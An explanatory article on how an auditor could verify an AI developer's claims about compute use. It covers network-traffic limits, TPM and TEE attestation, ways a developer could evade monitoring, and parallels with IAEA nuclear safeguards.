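# Attesting compute use to an auditor: from a developer's word to TPM and TEE attestation

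## Who attests what to whom?

An attestation of compute use is a signed statement about how an organisation uses its AI chips, or about the measurements that record that use. "Compute" means processing power and the chips that supply it. The organisation that makes the statement, usually an AI developer or a data center operator, is called the prover. The auditor, regulator or foreign government that checks it is called the verifier. A typical claim is that a group of chips only ran finished models for customers (inference) and did not train new ones. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

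### Why a developer would have to prove anything

The mildest case is a promise among companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI labs adopt common limits on their models and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offering to collaborate on shared measures. A lab that slows down under such a scheme will want evidence that its competitors did too.

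Regulation is a more formal case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers what would happen if the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, capped the computation that foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. The companies would report each customer's total twice a year and support it with billing and utilization records.

Between states the stakes are higher, because a state that holds back while its rival does not may end up weaker. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Cooperation can last if the game is repeated, but only if each side can detect the other's cheating. This became a practical matter in May 2026, when the Beijing summit set up US–Chinese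 talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* includes verification among the concerns that could trouble those talks. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could widen what the two countries can agree on, but note that the available methods differ in maturity.

Proof of compute use can also benefit the party that provides it. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to whole countries, which affects benign uses as well as military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable evidence of how buyers use their chips could replace some of these blanket bans.

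How much the verifier should distrust the prover is a design choice. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) models the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. With such a prover, an open refusal to cooperate is informative, and the danger is a false report that looks fine.

### Why looking at the machines does not settle it

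An inspector who walks through a data center can count the chips and trace the cables. Harack and colleagues expect human senses to pick up little else, which they consider an advantage because the visit leaks few secrets. But the visit also reveals little about what the chips compute. Shavit writes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Training and inference can also run on the same chips.

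Nuclear inspectors faced a similar difficulty, because the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material. A chip also keeps no trace of a job once new data overwrite its memory, whereas inspectors can sample the uranium that a centrifuge leaves behind. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to fully inspect all of the world's millions of AI chips at short intervals.

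The claim is also hard to prove because it is a negative. A developer can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it did not train a model, it has to account for what its chips were doing instead. Chip time is finite, so any hour the developer accounts for could not have been spent on a violation. This reasoning covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

Reading the prover's code, data and weights would tell the verifier far more, but these are what a developer most wants to keep secret, and a state that uses AI for military or intelligence work will guard them even more closely. Many proposals therefore look for a measurement that reveals the kind of work but little of its content. If the prover supplies the measurement, however, the verifier is again relying on a self-report, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting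 does not replace external oversight and verification. Attestation is meant to make that self-report more trustworthy.

### Where the idea came from

Shavit's 2023 paper set out the prover–verifier problem for AI training, and its proposed design already used attestation. Firmware (the low-level software built into a device) would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, and hardware features would attest that this firmware was in place. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the two sides would check that retraining from the transcript reproduced the saved weights. Governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Baker's companion study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), concluded that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to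 levels that arms control had managed before.

A later survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), covers ten ways to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centers, with likely evasions for each. Another, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), contrasts agreements that other countries can check with agreements that are only "trust-backed". It also develops the "fixed set", an idea Kulp and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. In a fixed set, a group of chips, say 128, communicate at full speed among themselves, while traffic in and out of the group is throttled so that it can serve a model but cannot usefully join a large training run.

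Two long reports in 2025 gave the field most of its present structure. Baker and colleagues divided the task into checking a developer's declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. They described six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, two kinds of external device (network taps and sensors for quantities such as power), whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They also warned that the layers built on chips and devices will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues, who credit Shavit's scheme as the main inspiration for much of their report, estimated optimistically that rules for data centers could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. An attestation about one cluster helps only with known data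 centers, because it cannot show that the developer has no other cluster.

By 2026 researchers were also building and testing such mechanisms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an outside sensor can recognise hidden training from the electricity a chip draws. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, prototyped the bandwidth limit on working machines. Their supervisor was Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The prototype's July 2026 report is a good running example because it spells out who must attest to what.

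### A cluster and its monitor

A cluster is a set of servers wired together to work on shared jobs. Each server is a node and holds several AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Chips inside a node exchange data over short, fast connections. Data going to another node leaves through a network card and travels over a cable. A link is any path that can carry data between nodes or out of the cluster.

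The network card keeps running totals of the bytes and packets it has sent and received. The difference between two readings of these traffic counters gives the amount of traffic in the time between them. If a byte counter rises by 30 million in 15 seconds, the link carried an average of 2 million bytes a second over that time. The counters don't record what the bytes meant.

A monitoring agent is a small program on each node that reads the counters at fixed intervals and sends the readings to a central database. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used Prometheus, a common open-source database for time series, and sampled every 15 seconds. An alerting tool compares the stored figures with a threshold, and a dashboard plots them. Only an export leaves the developer's premises, either as access to the live dashboard or as a periodic report.

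Traffic volume helps distinguish large-scale training from inference. In training, nodes train copies of one model on different data, and after each step they must exchange gradients, the corrections each copy has computed for the weights. Inference nodes, which serve customers, don't need to communicate with one another. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a training node needs roughly 100 billion bytes a second and an inference node roughly one million.

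### The protocol

In the MIRI prototype, the prover owns the infrastructure and must report on its network use. The verifier sets the threshold, supplies the monitoring software, and works from the exported data.

1. **Agree on a limit.** The verifier proposes a default cap on traffic between nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider 1 to 10 megabits per second reasonable at present, which is at most 1.25 million bytes a second. The prover is expected to accept. If it can demonstrate that its inference work needs unusually heavy traffic between nodes, the two sides may negotiate a different figure.
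2. **Install the agent and attest to its exports.** The prover puts the verifier's agent on its nodes and sets up the reporting as the verifier specifies, including how often the agent reads the counters and how often reports go out. The prover then attests that the exported metrics are accurate and complete.
3. **Check the exports.** The verifier opens the dashboard or the saved reports and looks at whether the signals stay below the agreed thresholds for every pair of nodes. If they do, the verifier considers the prover compliant.

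The final check is a simple comparison of numbers. Nearly all the difficulty is in the attestation, because the verifier writes the agent but the prover installs it, administers the operating system it runs on, and sends the reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that this makes their version "trivially spoofable." They accepted the weakness because they wanted something companies could easily adopt as a confidence-building measure within one country.

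Whatever its form, the attestation must cover two claims. The coverage claim is that the monitoring agent accounts for all links between nodes, and the integrity claim is that nobody has tampered with the reported metrics. Both are needed because a developer could otherwise run training traffic over an unmonitored link or falsify the metrics from monitored ones.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow two grades of attestation. In the minimal, trust-based grade, the prover asserts compliance and nobody verifies the assertion independently. The stronger, hardware-rooted grade uses a security component in the machine, which could be a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TPM is a chip or firmware component that records which software a computer loaded and signs the record. A TEE is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest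 to the code it started. The prototype uses neither, so the stronger grade remains a proposal.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" has two meanings in that protocol, both listed in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One is issuing a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. The other is a process in which a device digitally signs measurements stored securely in hardware, and the party that requested them validates both the signature and the measurements.

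An attestation can come from a person or a device. A company officer can sign a declaration about anything they are willing to put their name to, including the absence of a second network. The declaration's force comes from the consequences the officer would face for lying. A device can attest to much less. A TPM can report which software started on its own machine, but it cannot detect an extra cable on a neighbouring server. The report's force comes from a key that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to extract.

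Even with hardware attestation, the company makes the coverage claim and the integrity claim to the auditor. The device's signed report is evidence for part of those claims.

Sources differ on who the "attester" is. The *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses "Attester" for the system that produces evidence about itself, while in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) the attester is the developer. RATS also defines a "Verifier", which appraises the evidence, and a "Relying Party", which acts on the result. An auditor who receives a device's report directly would be both.

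### Hashes, signatures, nonces and roots of trust

Device attestation rests on a few standard tools from cryptography.

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Under NIST's *Hash function* definition, it must be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two inputs that share one. A verifier that supplied the monitoring agent can compute the agent's hash in advance and compare it with the hash that the prover's machine reports. If someone changes one line of the agent, the two hashes will differ. Hashes also let a prover commit to a record without showing it. A developer could hand over the hash of each day's traffic log and reveal the log only on request. The verifier could then confirm that nobody had changed the log since the hash was handed over, but not that the log was accurate when it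 was written.

A signer creates a **digital signature** with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature shows where the data came from, shows that nobody has altered them since, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. It does not show that the data are correct, because a machine can produce a valid signature on a false traffic figure.

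A **nonce** is a value that the parties use only once. Its purpose, according to NIST's *nonce* entry, is to guarantee that data is live rather than replayed. Without a nonce, a prover could record the machine's signed report while running the approved agent, then replace the agent and keep sending the old report. The verifier prevents this by sending a new random number with each request and accepting only a signed report that includes that number.

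A **root of trust** is a component that the verifier has to assume is honest and sound, because there is nothing further to check. One of the definitions under NIST's *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The verifier believes the report because of its signature, believes the signature because only the device holds the private key, and believes that only the device holds the key because the manufacturer says it built the device that way. The starting point is the developer's management in a trust-based attestation, and a chip and the company that made it in a hardware-rooted one. The developer still controls the building where the chip is kept.

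## What do accurate and complete exports prove about how the chips were used?

If the prover's attestation is true, the monitoring agent watched every link and nobody altered its readings, so the auditor knows how many bytes crossed each link in each interval. To conclude anything about training, the auditor must also assume that nobody can train a large model across nodes without moving far more data than inference does. With the methods developers normally use on large models, training moves at least 100,000 times as much data as inference. The assumption is much less reliable for small models and for training methods that need less communication.

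### Why training moves more data

After each training step, nodes exchange gradients that contain one number for every parameter in the model. The size of the exchange therefore depends on the size of the model, even when each node has processed little text. An inference node only receives a user's text and sends a reply.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin based their estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per number, one set of gradients is about 1.3 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes), and a node must both send and receive that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the link carries about 270 billion bytes a second, which they round down to 100 billion. For serving the same model, they assumed that each GPU handles up to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at two bytes per token. A node with 72 GPUs then moves about 1.4 megabytes (MB, a million bytes) a second,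 slightly above the highest default cap in their protocol, 1.25 MB/s. A fully loaded node would therefore need a negotiated limit or better compression.

Scher and Thiergart made a similar estimate in 2024 for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Training needed 131 gigabytes (GB, a billion bytes) a second in each direction for every group of 128 GPUs, against 85 kilobytes (kB) a second for inference. The ratio of 1.5 million is much larger than the one for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the difference comes from serving speed, because the ratio shrinks as inference gets faster and the Llama estimate assumed only about 300 tokens a second per GPU.

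A developer could also split the model itself, so that each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. This takes less traffic than exchanging gradients, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cap of 1 megabit (0.125 MB) a second would let through only 12.5 tokens a second. The Llama training run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

### The prototype on two nodes

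Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two Microsoft Azure nodes joined by a single 12.5 GB/s Ethernet link. Each node had two Nvidia A100 GPUs. For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 400 steps, then a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Both runs used all four GPUs.

For inference, they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that answered text prompts, an image generator (Stable Diffusion XL), and a video generator (Wan2.2) that made clips of about five seconds. The agent recorded bytes and packets between nodes, bytes between GPUs inside a node, and a running total of bytes sent.

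Training traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, while text inference stayed around 10 kB/s. Image generation produced the most inference traffic, with bursts of about 700 kB/s at one request every two seconds. Video produced less because each clip took longer to compute. From these results they chose a rate threshold of 1 MB/s and a volume threshold of 2 GB in any hour. They also found that 1 MB/s would work as an enforced cap, because the training runs could not finish in a reasonable time under it.

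Two features of the test probably made the gap look wider than it would be in a real data center. The training runs spread the model's weights over both nodes and fetched them across the link at every step, which added to the gradient traffic. The text model fitted on a single node, so it hardly needed the link. Production systems often spread one copy of a model over dozens of GPUs on many nodes. A fixed set of 128 GPUs would keep the traffic between those nodes inside the boundary.

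The thresholds are provisional, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin set them partly by looking at the graphs. An image service that ran at 700 kB/s without a pause would send 2.5 GB in an hour and set off the volume alert, although it broke no rule. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend fitting the limit to the kind of inference and the number of requests, but a higher limit for a busy image service would leave more room for training traffic.

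### Sampling and model loading

The agent read the counters every 15 seconds, but a gradient exchange on a fast link can take milliseconds, so training traffic that came in spikes appeared on the dashboard as a flat line. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an adversary could avoid the rate alert by timing its bursts to fall between samples.

The volume alert limits what the adversary gains, because a running total counts every byte even though it loses their timing. The prototype's link can carry 15 MB in just over a millisecond, and over a 15-second interval that burst looks the same as a steady 1 MB/s. If the adversary sent such a burst in every interval, the total would reach 2 GB after about 33 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider volume the more reliable signal for this reason, and because alerts on momentary rates are noisy. Sampling matters even less if a device enforces the cap.

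Honest inference also exceeds the limits when a node first loads its model. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is 140 GB, or 70 times the hourly allowance. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit a second, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days. They suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the weights before they enter the cluster. Without such a check, a fast connection or burst would also let a developer bring in weights it had just trained elsewhere.

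### Training that communicates less

The more serious difficulty is that nodes do not have to exchange gradients at every training step. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the others. The nodes then average their changes to the weights, and each continues from the result.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle for most of the run, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which still triggered the 1 MB/s alert.

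They call this a naive bypass attempt, and it included no effort to hide the spikes. A more careful developer could send the same data slowly while the GPUs went on training. The hourly volume would then be the limiting factor. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form is 16 GB, so at 2 GB an hour a node can send one full set of changes every eight hours. The table extends this calculation to larger models, assuming each step takes 10 seconds. The last column also assumes the data is compressed by a factor of 117, which one method cited by Scher and Thiergart achieved without harming fine-tuning.

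| Parameters | Size of one exchange | Time between exchanges at 2 GB an hour | Time with 117-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 hours (2,880 steps) | 4 minutes (about 25 steps) |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 17 days (about 146,000 steps) | 3.5 hours (about 1,250 steps) |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 28 days (about 242,000 steps) | 5.7 hours (about 2,100 steps) |

In the studies that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million parameters trained about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than usual at 125 steps, and worse still at 500. An interval of 25 steps is much shorter than these, which suggests that it is workable. Accurate exports below both thresholds therefore cannot rule out that two nodes trained an 8-billion-parameter model together.

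For the largest models, the exports are better evidence, though how much better is uncertain. The intervals between exchanges are far too long without compression. Even compressed exchanges need longer intervals than those in the experiments Scher and Thiergart review, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on inference verification, cites Google results as showing that exchanges can be about 2,000 times rarer with little penalty. None of these sources shows that such savings carry over to the largest models. Scher and Thiergart also warn that multiplying the savings from compression and from rarer exchanges gives only a rough estimate.

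They nevertheless used that product to set their own limit. They assumed exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which brings the Llama run down to 13.1 MB/s, and then chose a cap of 1 megabit per second to slow even this version about 100-fold. The prototype's limit of 1 MB/s would slow it only 13-fold. A three-month run would take 25 years under the 1-megabit cap and a little over three years under the prototype's limit. Either limit would need revision as methods improve.

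### Training that stays under any limit

An auditor can't use traffic counts between nodes to detect training inside a single node. This matters more if the agreement permits larger nodes. In the Llama run, a group of 128 GPUs processed about 21,000 tokens a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that would require developers to declare training runs above 10²² operations and would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). One group of 128 GPUs would pass the first threshold in a little over two days and the second in about seven and a half months, without having to send gradients to another group.

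Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another gap. It freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the nodes have much less to exchange. If the added weights came to 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model, one exchange would be 160 MB, and the 2 GB allowance would cover twelve exchanges an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA. It suits adapting an existing model, but they also list training a model from scratch with LoRA among the cases that need study.

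Reinforcement learning is even harder to rule out. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can be most of the computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates attempts on its monitored chips and computes the updates in a small secret data center. The monitored chips would be running inference, and every reading from them could be accurate. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that developers will come to spend most of their computation generating synthetic training data, which would create the same problem.

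This developer would still have to bring updated weights in and send the results out. At 100 kB/s, a 3 GB model takes about eight hours to load. The essay judges this delay tolerable and concludes that traffic limits alone might hardly slow such training. It proposes three further checks, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- proof that the declared inference work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory;
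- erasing the machines' memory every few minutes;
- recomputing a sample of outputs closely enough that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry something else.

The essay originally left open whether anyone could build these at short notice. Its author became more hopeful in a later edit, especially about proof of memory and recomputation.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Exports can include hardware readings as well as network traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The data came from about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. Training has a physical signature because it needs about three times the energy of inference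 for the same number of tokens. The extra energy goes to the backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes twice as much computation as the forward pass.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in new ways and retrained the classifier on the disguises. They tested it on unfamiliar disguises by leaving each of 20 families of disguise out of its training data in turn. The classifier still recognised at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs in one node, which traffic counts between nodes would miss. It did worst when an evader who knew how it worked mixed LoRA with inference, catching only about 43% of those cases.

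False alarms are a practical problem too. The classifier misclassified other work as training 3% of the time. At a site with 10,000 GPUs running only inference, that would mean about 300 apparent violations at any moment. The auditor could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe around its supply cable. From five seconds of data, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The four disguises they tried reduced the evader's training speed by 28% to 69%. LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest to catch, and even a classifier trained on the other disguises detected it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending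 on the model. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power as the weights update. Because they designed the rule for this disguise, that figure is a poor guide to how well the method would detect a new one.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores the case where the auditor trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The GPU runs test computations whose timing and memory behavior indicate how heavily it is in use. This could help an auditor look for undeclared work, but it is evidence more of the amount of activity than of its purpose.

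A classifier that separates training from inference would not expose the reinforcement-learning scheme, because the monitored chips would be running genuine inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that the distinction may become an unreliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from inference-time computation and the two kinds of work become more alike.

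### Is "inference only" the right claim to prove?

These weaknesses bear on a current dispute over which kind of verification to prioritize. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against staking most technical and political effort on showing that chips only run permitted models. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed amount of computation. This would let some training continue, though Lui concedes that it is arguably harder. Lui also accepts that inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause.

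The main argument for verifying inference first is that it would let data centers run during a pause on training. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the verification tools are not ready. Working tools would let the data centers reopen for inference. The AI 2040 plan, which Lui cites as an example of this approach, would verify inference first and training later. An earlier essay, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, doubts that the software version of the problem is worth solving. It suggests putting the GPUs in one data center in Greenland, where American and Chinese technicians would set up each GPU together. The auditor would then have much less to infer from exported readings, but both governments would have to agree to share the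 site.

Other proposals require finer distinctions than the one between training and inference. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to serving outside customers, and auditors to check the reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic limits cannot even distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. A chip serving a customer can send the same number of bytes as a chip generating data for the company's next model.

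## What must the attestation cover?

Each of the prover's two claims covers every link at every moment of the audit period. Some notation helps show what fails when either claim is false.

### The two claims in symbols

- *L*(*t*) is the set of all links that exist at time *t*.
- *M*(*t*) is the subset of those links that the agent monitors.
- *B*(*i*, *t*) is the true number of bytes that have crossed link *i* up to time *t*.
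- *R*(*i*, *t*) is the total that the export gives for that link and time.
- *c* is the agreed limit in bytes per second.

The auditor sees only *R*. For each monitored link, and for each pair of consecutive readings at times *s* and *t*, the auditor checks that

*R*(*i*, *t*) − *R*(*i*, *s*) ≤ *c* × (*t* − *s*).

The auditor wants to know whether the same inequality holds for *B* on every link in *L*. The integrity claim is that *R* equals *B* at every reading. If so, the auditor can replace the reported totals with the true ones and conclude that no monitored link exceeded the limit on average between readings. The coverage claim is that *M* equals *L* throughout the period, which extends the result to all links. If either claim is false for an hour, the conclusion does not follow for that hour.

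Both claims are slightly stronger than the auditor needs. The readings can overstate the prover's traffic, since that harms only the prover, but they must never understate it. The monitoring can also leave out a link that is physically too slow to matter, such as a serial console line at 115,200 bits a second, which carries less than 15 kB/s.

When several cables join two nodes, the auditor has to apply the limit to the cables' combined traffic. Otherwise, two nodes joined by eight cables could exchange 8 MB/s while each cable stayed at 1 MB/s. A network card's counter doesn't separate traffic by destination. This made no difference in the MIRI prototype, which had two nodes and one cable. In a larger cluster, a cap on each node's total traffic would also cap its traffic with each other node, but customers' requests would count toward that total.

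### A hidden cable and a false counter

Suppose two 100-gigabit cables connect two nodes, and the agent monitors only the first, which carries 10 kB/s of text inference. The second can carry 12.5 GB/s, which is 12,500 times a limit of 1 MB/s. At that speed, the nodes can exchange a full set of gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model (16 GB) in 1.3 seconds. Under the limit, the exchange would take almost four and a half hours. Every number in the export would still be true, and a signature on it would be valid.

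A single unmonitored cable could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate, so monitoring 99 links out of 100 doesn't give the auditor 99% of the assurance. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a few compromised devices could do the same.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that their monitor is incomplete. It covered the main Ethernet card and PCIe (the connection between chips and cards inside a server) because their own workloads sent traffic there. They write that an exhaustive monitor would include every physical network card and the management networks, which administrators use to control the machines remotely. A one-gigabit-per-second management port can carry 125 times the limit. Their experiments did not test the coverage claim, since they knew where their traffic went.

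Suppose the agent watches every link, but something divides the byte counts by 3,000. Training traffic of 2 GB/s then appears as 667 kB/s, which is below the rate limit. Over an hour, the false readings still total 2.4 GB, which sets off the prototype's 2 GB volume alert. A forger who divided by 200,000 would avoid both alerts, and the training run would look like text inference at 10 kB/s.

Other readings can expose a careless forgery. The prototype recorded about 100,000 packets a second during training. If the forger divided only the byte count by 3,000, the export would show fewer than 7 bytes per packet, but the smallest Ethernet frame has 64. A more careful forger would scale both counts, or replay readings from a day of real inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that an average developer could hide violations without much effort.

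### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors work with a similar pair of claims. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starting from what each state declares. The IAEA (2013) told its governing board that its comprehensive agreements give it both the right and the duty to verify that these declarations are correct and complete. Correctness corresponds to the integrity claim and completeness to the coverage claim.

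The agency learned the difference in Iraq in 1991, when its inspectors uncovered a secret weapons program after two decades of concentrating on declared material at declared sites. More accurate measurements at those sites would not have revealed what was happening elsewhere.

The IAEA's conclusions now reflect how much it could verify. For 2024, it assessed 137 states that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material because, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. An auditor who trusts the readings but not the coverage claim can similarly conclude only that no monitored link exceeded the limit.

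The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes "transit matching", in which the agency compares each reported shipment of nuclear material with the receipt reported at the other end. An auditor could likewise compare the bytes one node in a cluster reports sending with the bytes another reports receiving. This would catch a false counter at one end of a cable, but not a cable that neither node reports or a prover that scales both counters by the same factor.

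The glossary also says that a state with nothing to report under a heading should write "nothing to declare". Similarly, a prover could be required to list every type of port on every node, and write "none" where a node has no ports of that type. The prover would then have to make a false statement to leave out a port.

Matching and forms still mostly check a declaration against itself. According to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, assurance that a state's declaration is complete comes from the agency's ability to detect what the state has not declared. For a cluster, that means looking for links without relying on the prover's list.

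Baker and colleagues also want declarations of AI compute to be correct and complete, and note that a rational cheater will exploit the weaker check. If an auditor would catch a false reading 95% of the time but a hidden link only 20%, the chance of catching that cheater is about 20%. Small violations of both kinds could also combine into a large one, so they suggest setting the threshold for each at, for example, half the overall threshold.

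### From the wire to the auditor

The integrity claim covers a chain of hardware and software. If a training run sends 2 GB/s, the card's byte counter should rise by 30 billion between two readings 15 seconds apart. That figure passes through six stages before the auditor sees it.

| Stage | What happens there | Who controls it | What could expose a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | Counts the bytes that cross the port | The manufacturer writes the firmware; the prover owns the card and can update it | A count at the other end of the cable; a hash of the firmware |
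| Driver | Reads the card's counter and passes it on | Prover | A hash of the driver |
| Operating system | Makes the running total available to other programs | Prover | A hash of the system and its settings |
| Agent | Reads the total every 15 seconds and labels it with the link's name | Verifier writes it; prover installs and configures it | A hash of the agent and its settings |
| Database | Adds the time and stores the reading | Prover | A signature that the agent put on the reading |
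| Report or dashboard | Averages the readings and plots them | Prover | Recalculation from the signed readings |

The division by 3,000 could happen at any of these stages, and the auditor would see the same graph. An engineer could add it to the source code of an open-source driver or to the formula behind a dashboard panel. Prometheus, the database in the prototype, normally collects readings by requesting a page of plain text from each agent. Unless the two sides authenticate each other, a short script at the agent's address could supply invented numbers.

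A signature protects a reading only after a device or program adds it. If the agent signs, the auditor can detect later edits in the database or the report, but the agent will sign a false total if the driver supplies one. Signing as close to the wire as possible is therefore better. O'Gara and colleagues argue that securing each component of a chip that measures its own activity is not enough, because an attacker could also alter the data on its way from the counter to the component that signs it. The hashes in the table have a similar weakness, since a compromised operating system could report the expected ones. TPMs and TEEs are meant to make such reports harder to fake.

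Errors can enter the chain even when no one is dishonest. Large training clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of two machines without passing it through the operating system. The operating system's ordinary traffic totals can miss this data, so the agent has to read separate counters. On InfiniBand, a common alternative to Ethernet in such clusters, the standard data counter uses units of four bytes. An agent that read the count as bytes would report a quarter of the actual traffic. Neither problem arose in the prototype, which used plain Ethernet without RDMA.

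### Which machine, and when

A true reading can still mislead if the auditor is wrong about where it came from. Suppose a prover runs inference on 50 nodes and trains a model on another 50. It could send the inference nodes' readings twice, the second time under the training nodes' names and with small random changes. To prevent this, each node needs its own signing key. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device creates a key pair and shares the public key before measurement begins, so the verifier can tell which device signed each reading. The IAEA likewise requires assurance that data are genuine and came from a particular instrument.

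The auditor also has to know when the machine took each reading. Prometheus normally stamps readings with the time on the database server, whose clock the prover controls. A nonce from the auditor sets the earliest time the prover could have signed the report, and the report's arrival sets the latest. If the auditor sends a nonce every hour, each report covers 240 readings from each link, and the prover has up to an hour to alter them before sending them. Shorter intervals give the prover less time to alter readings.

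Gaps between readings can also hide traffic. A 100-gigabit link can carry 45 TB in one unmonitored hour. If the agent stops but the card keeps counting, the next reading will include all of that traffic, and the auditor loses only its timing. But restarting the machine or reloading the driver can reset the total to zero, which erases the count of traffic since the last reading. The attestation should therefore cover restarts as well as missing readings, and an auditor should never treat a missing reading as zero traffic.

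Inspectors call the goal continuity of knowledge, and they lost it in Iran. The IAEA stopped its verification work there in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked nuclear sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued in February, could therefore only estimate the enriched uranium stockpile, at 9,874.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. Satellite images showed vehicles near a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency couldn't determine the purpose of any activity at the bombed sites without access. Inspectors had still not returned to those sites in November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

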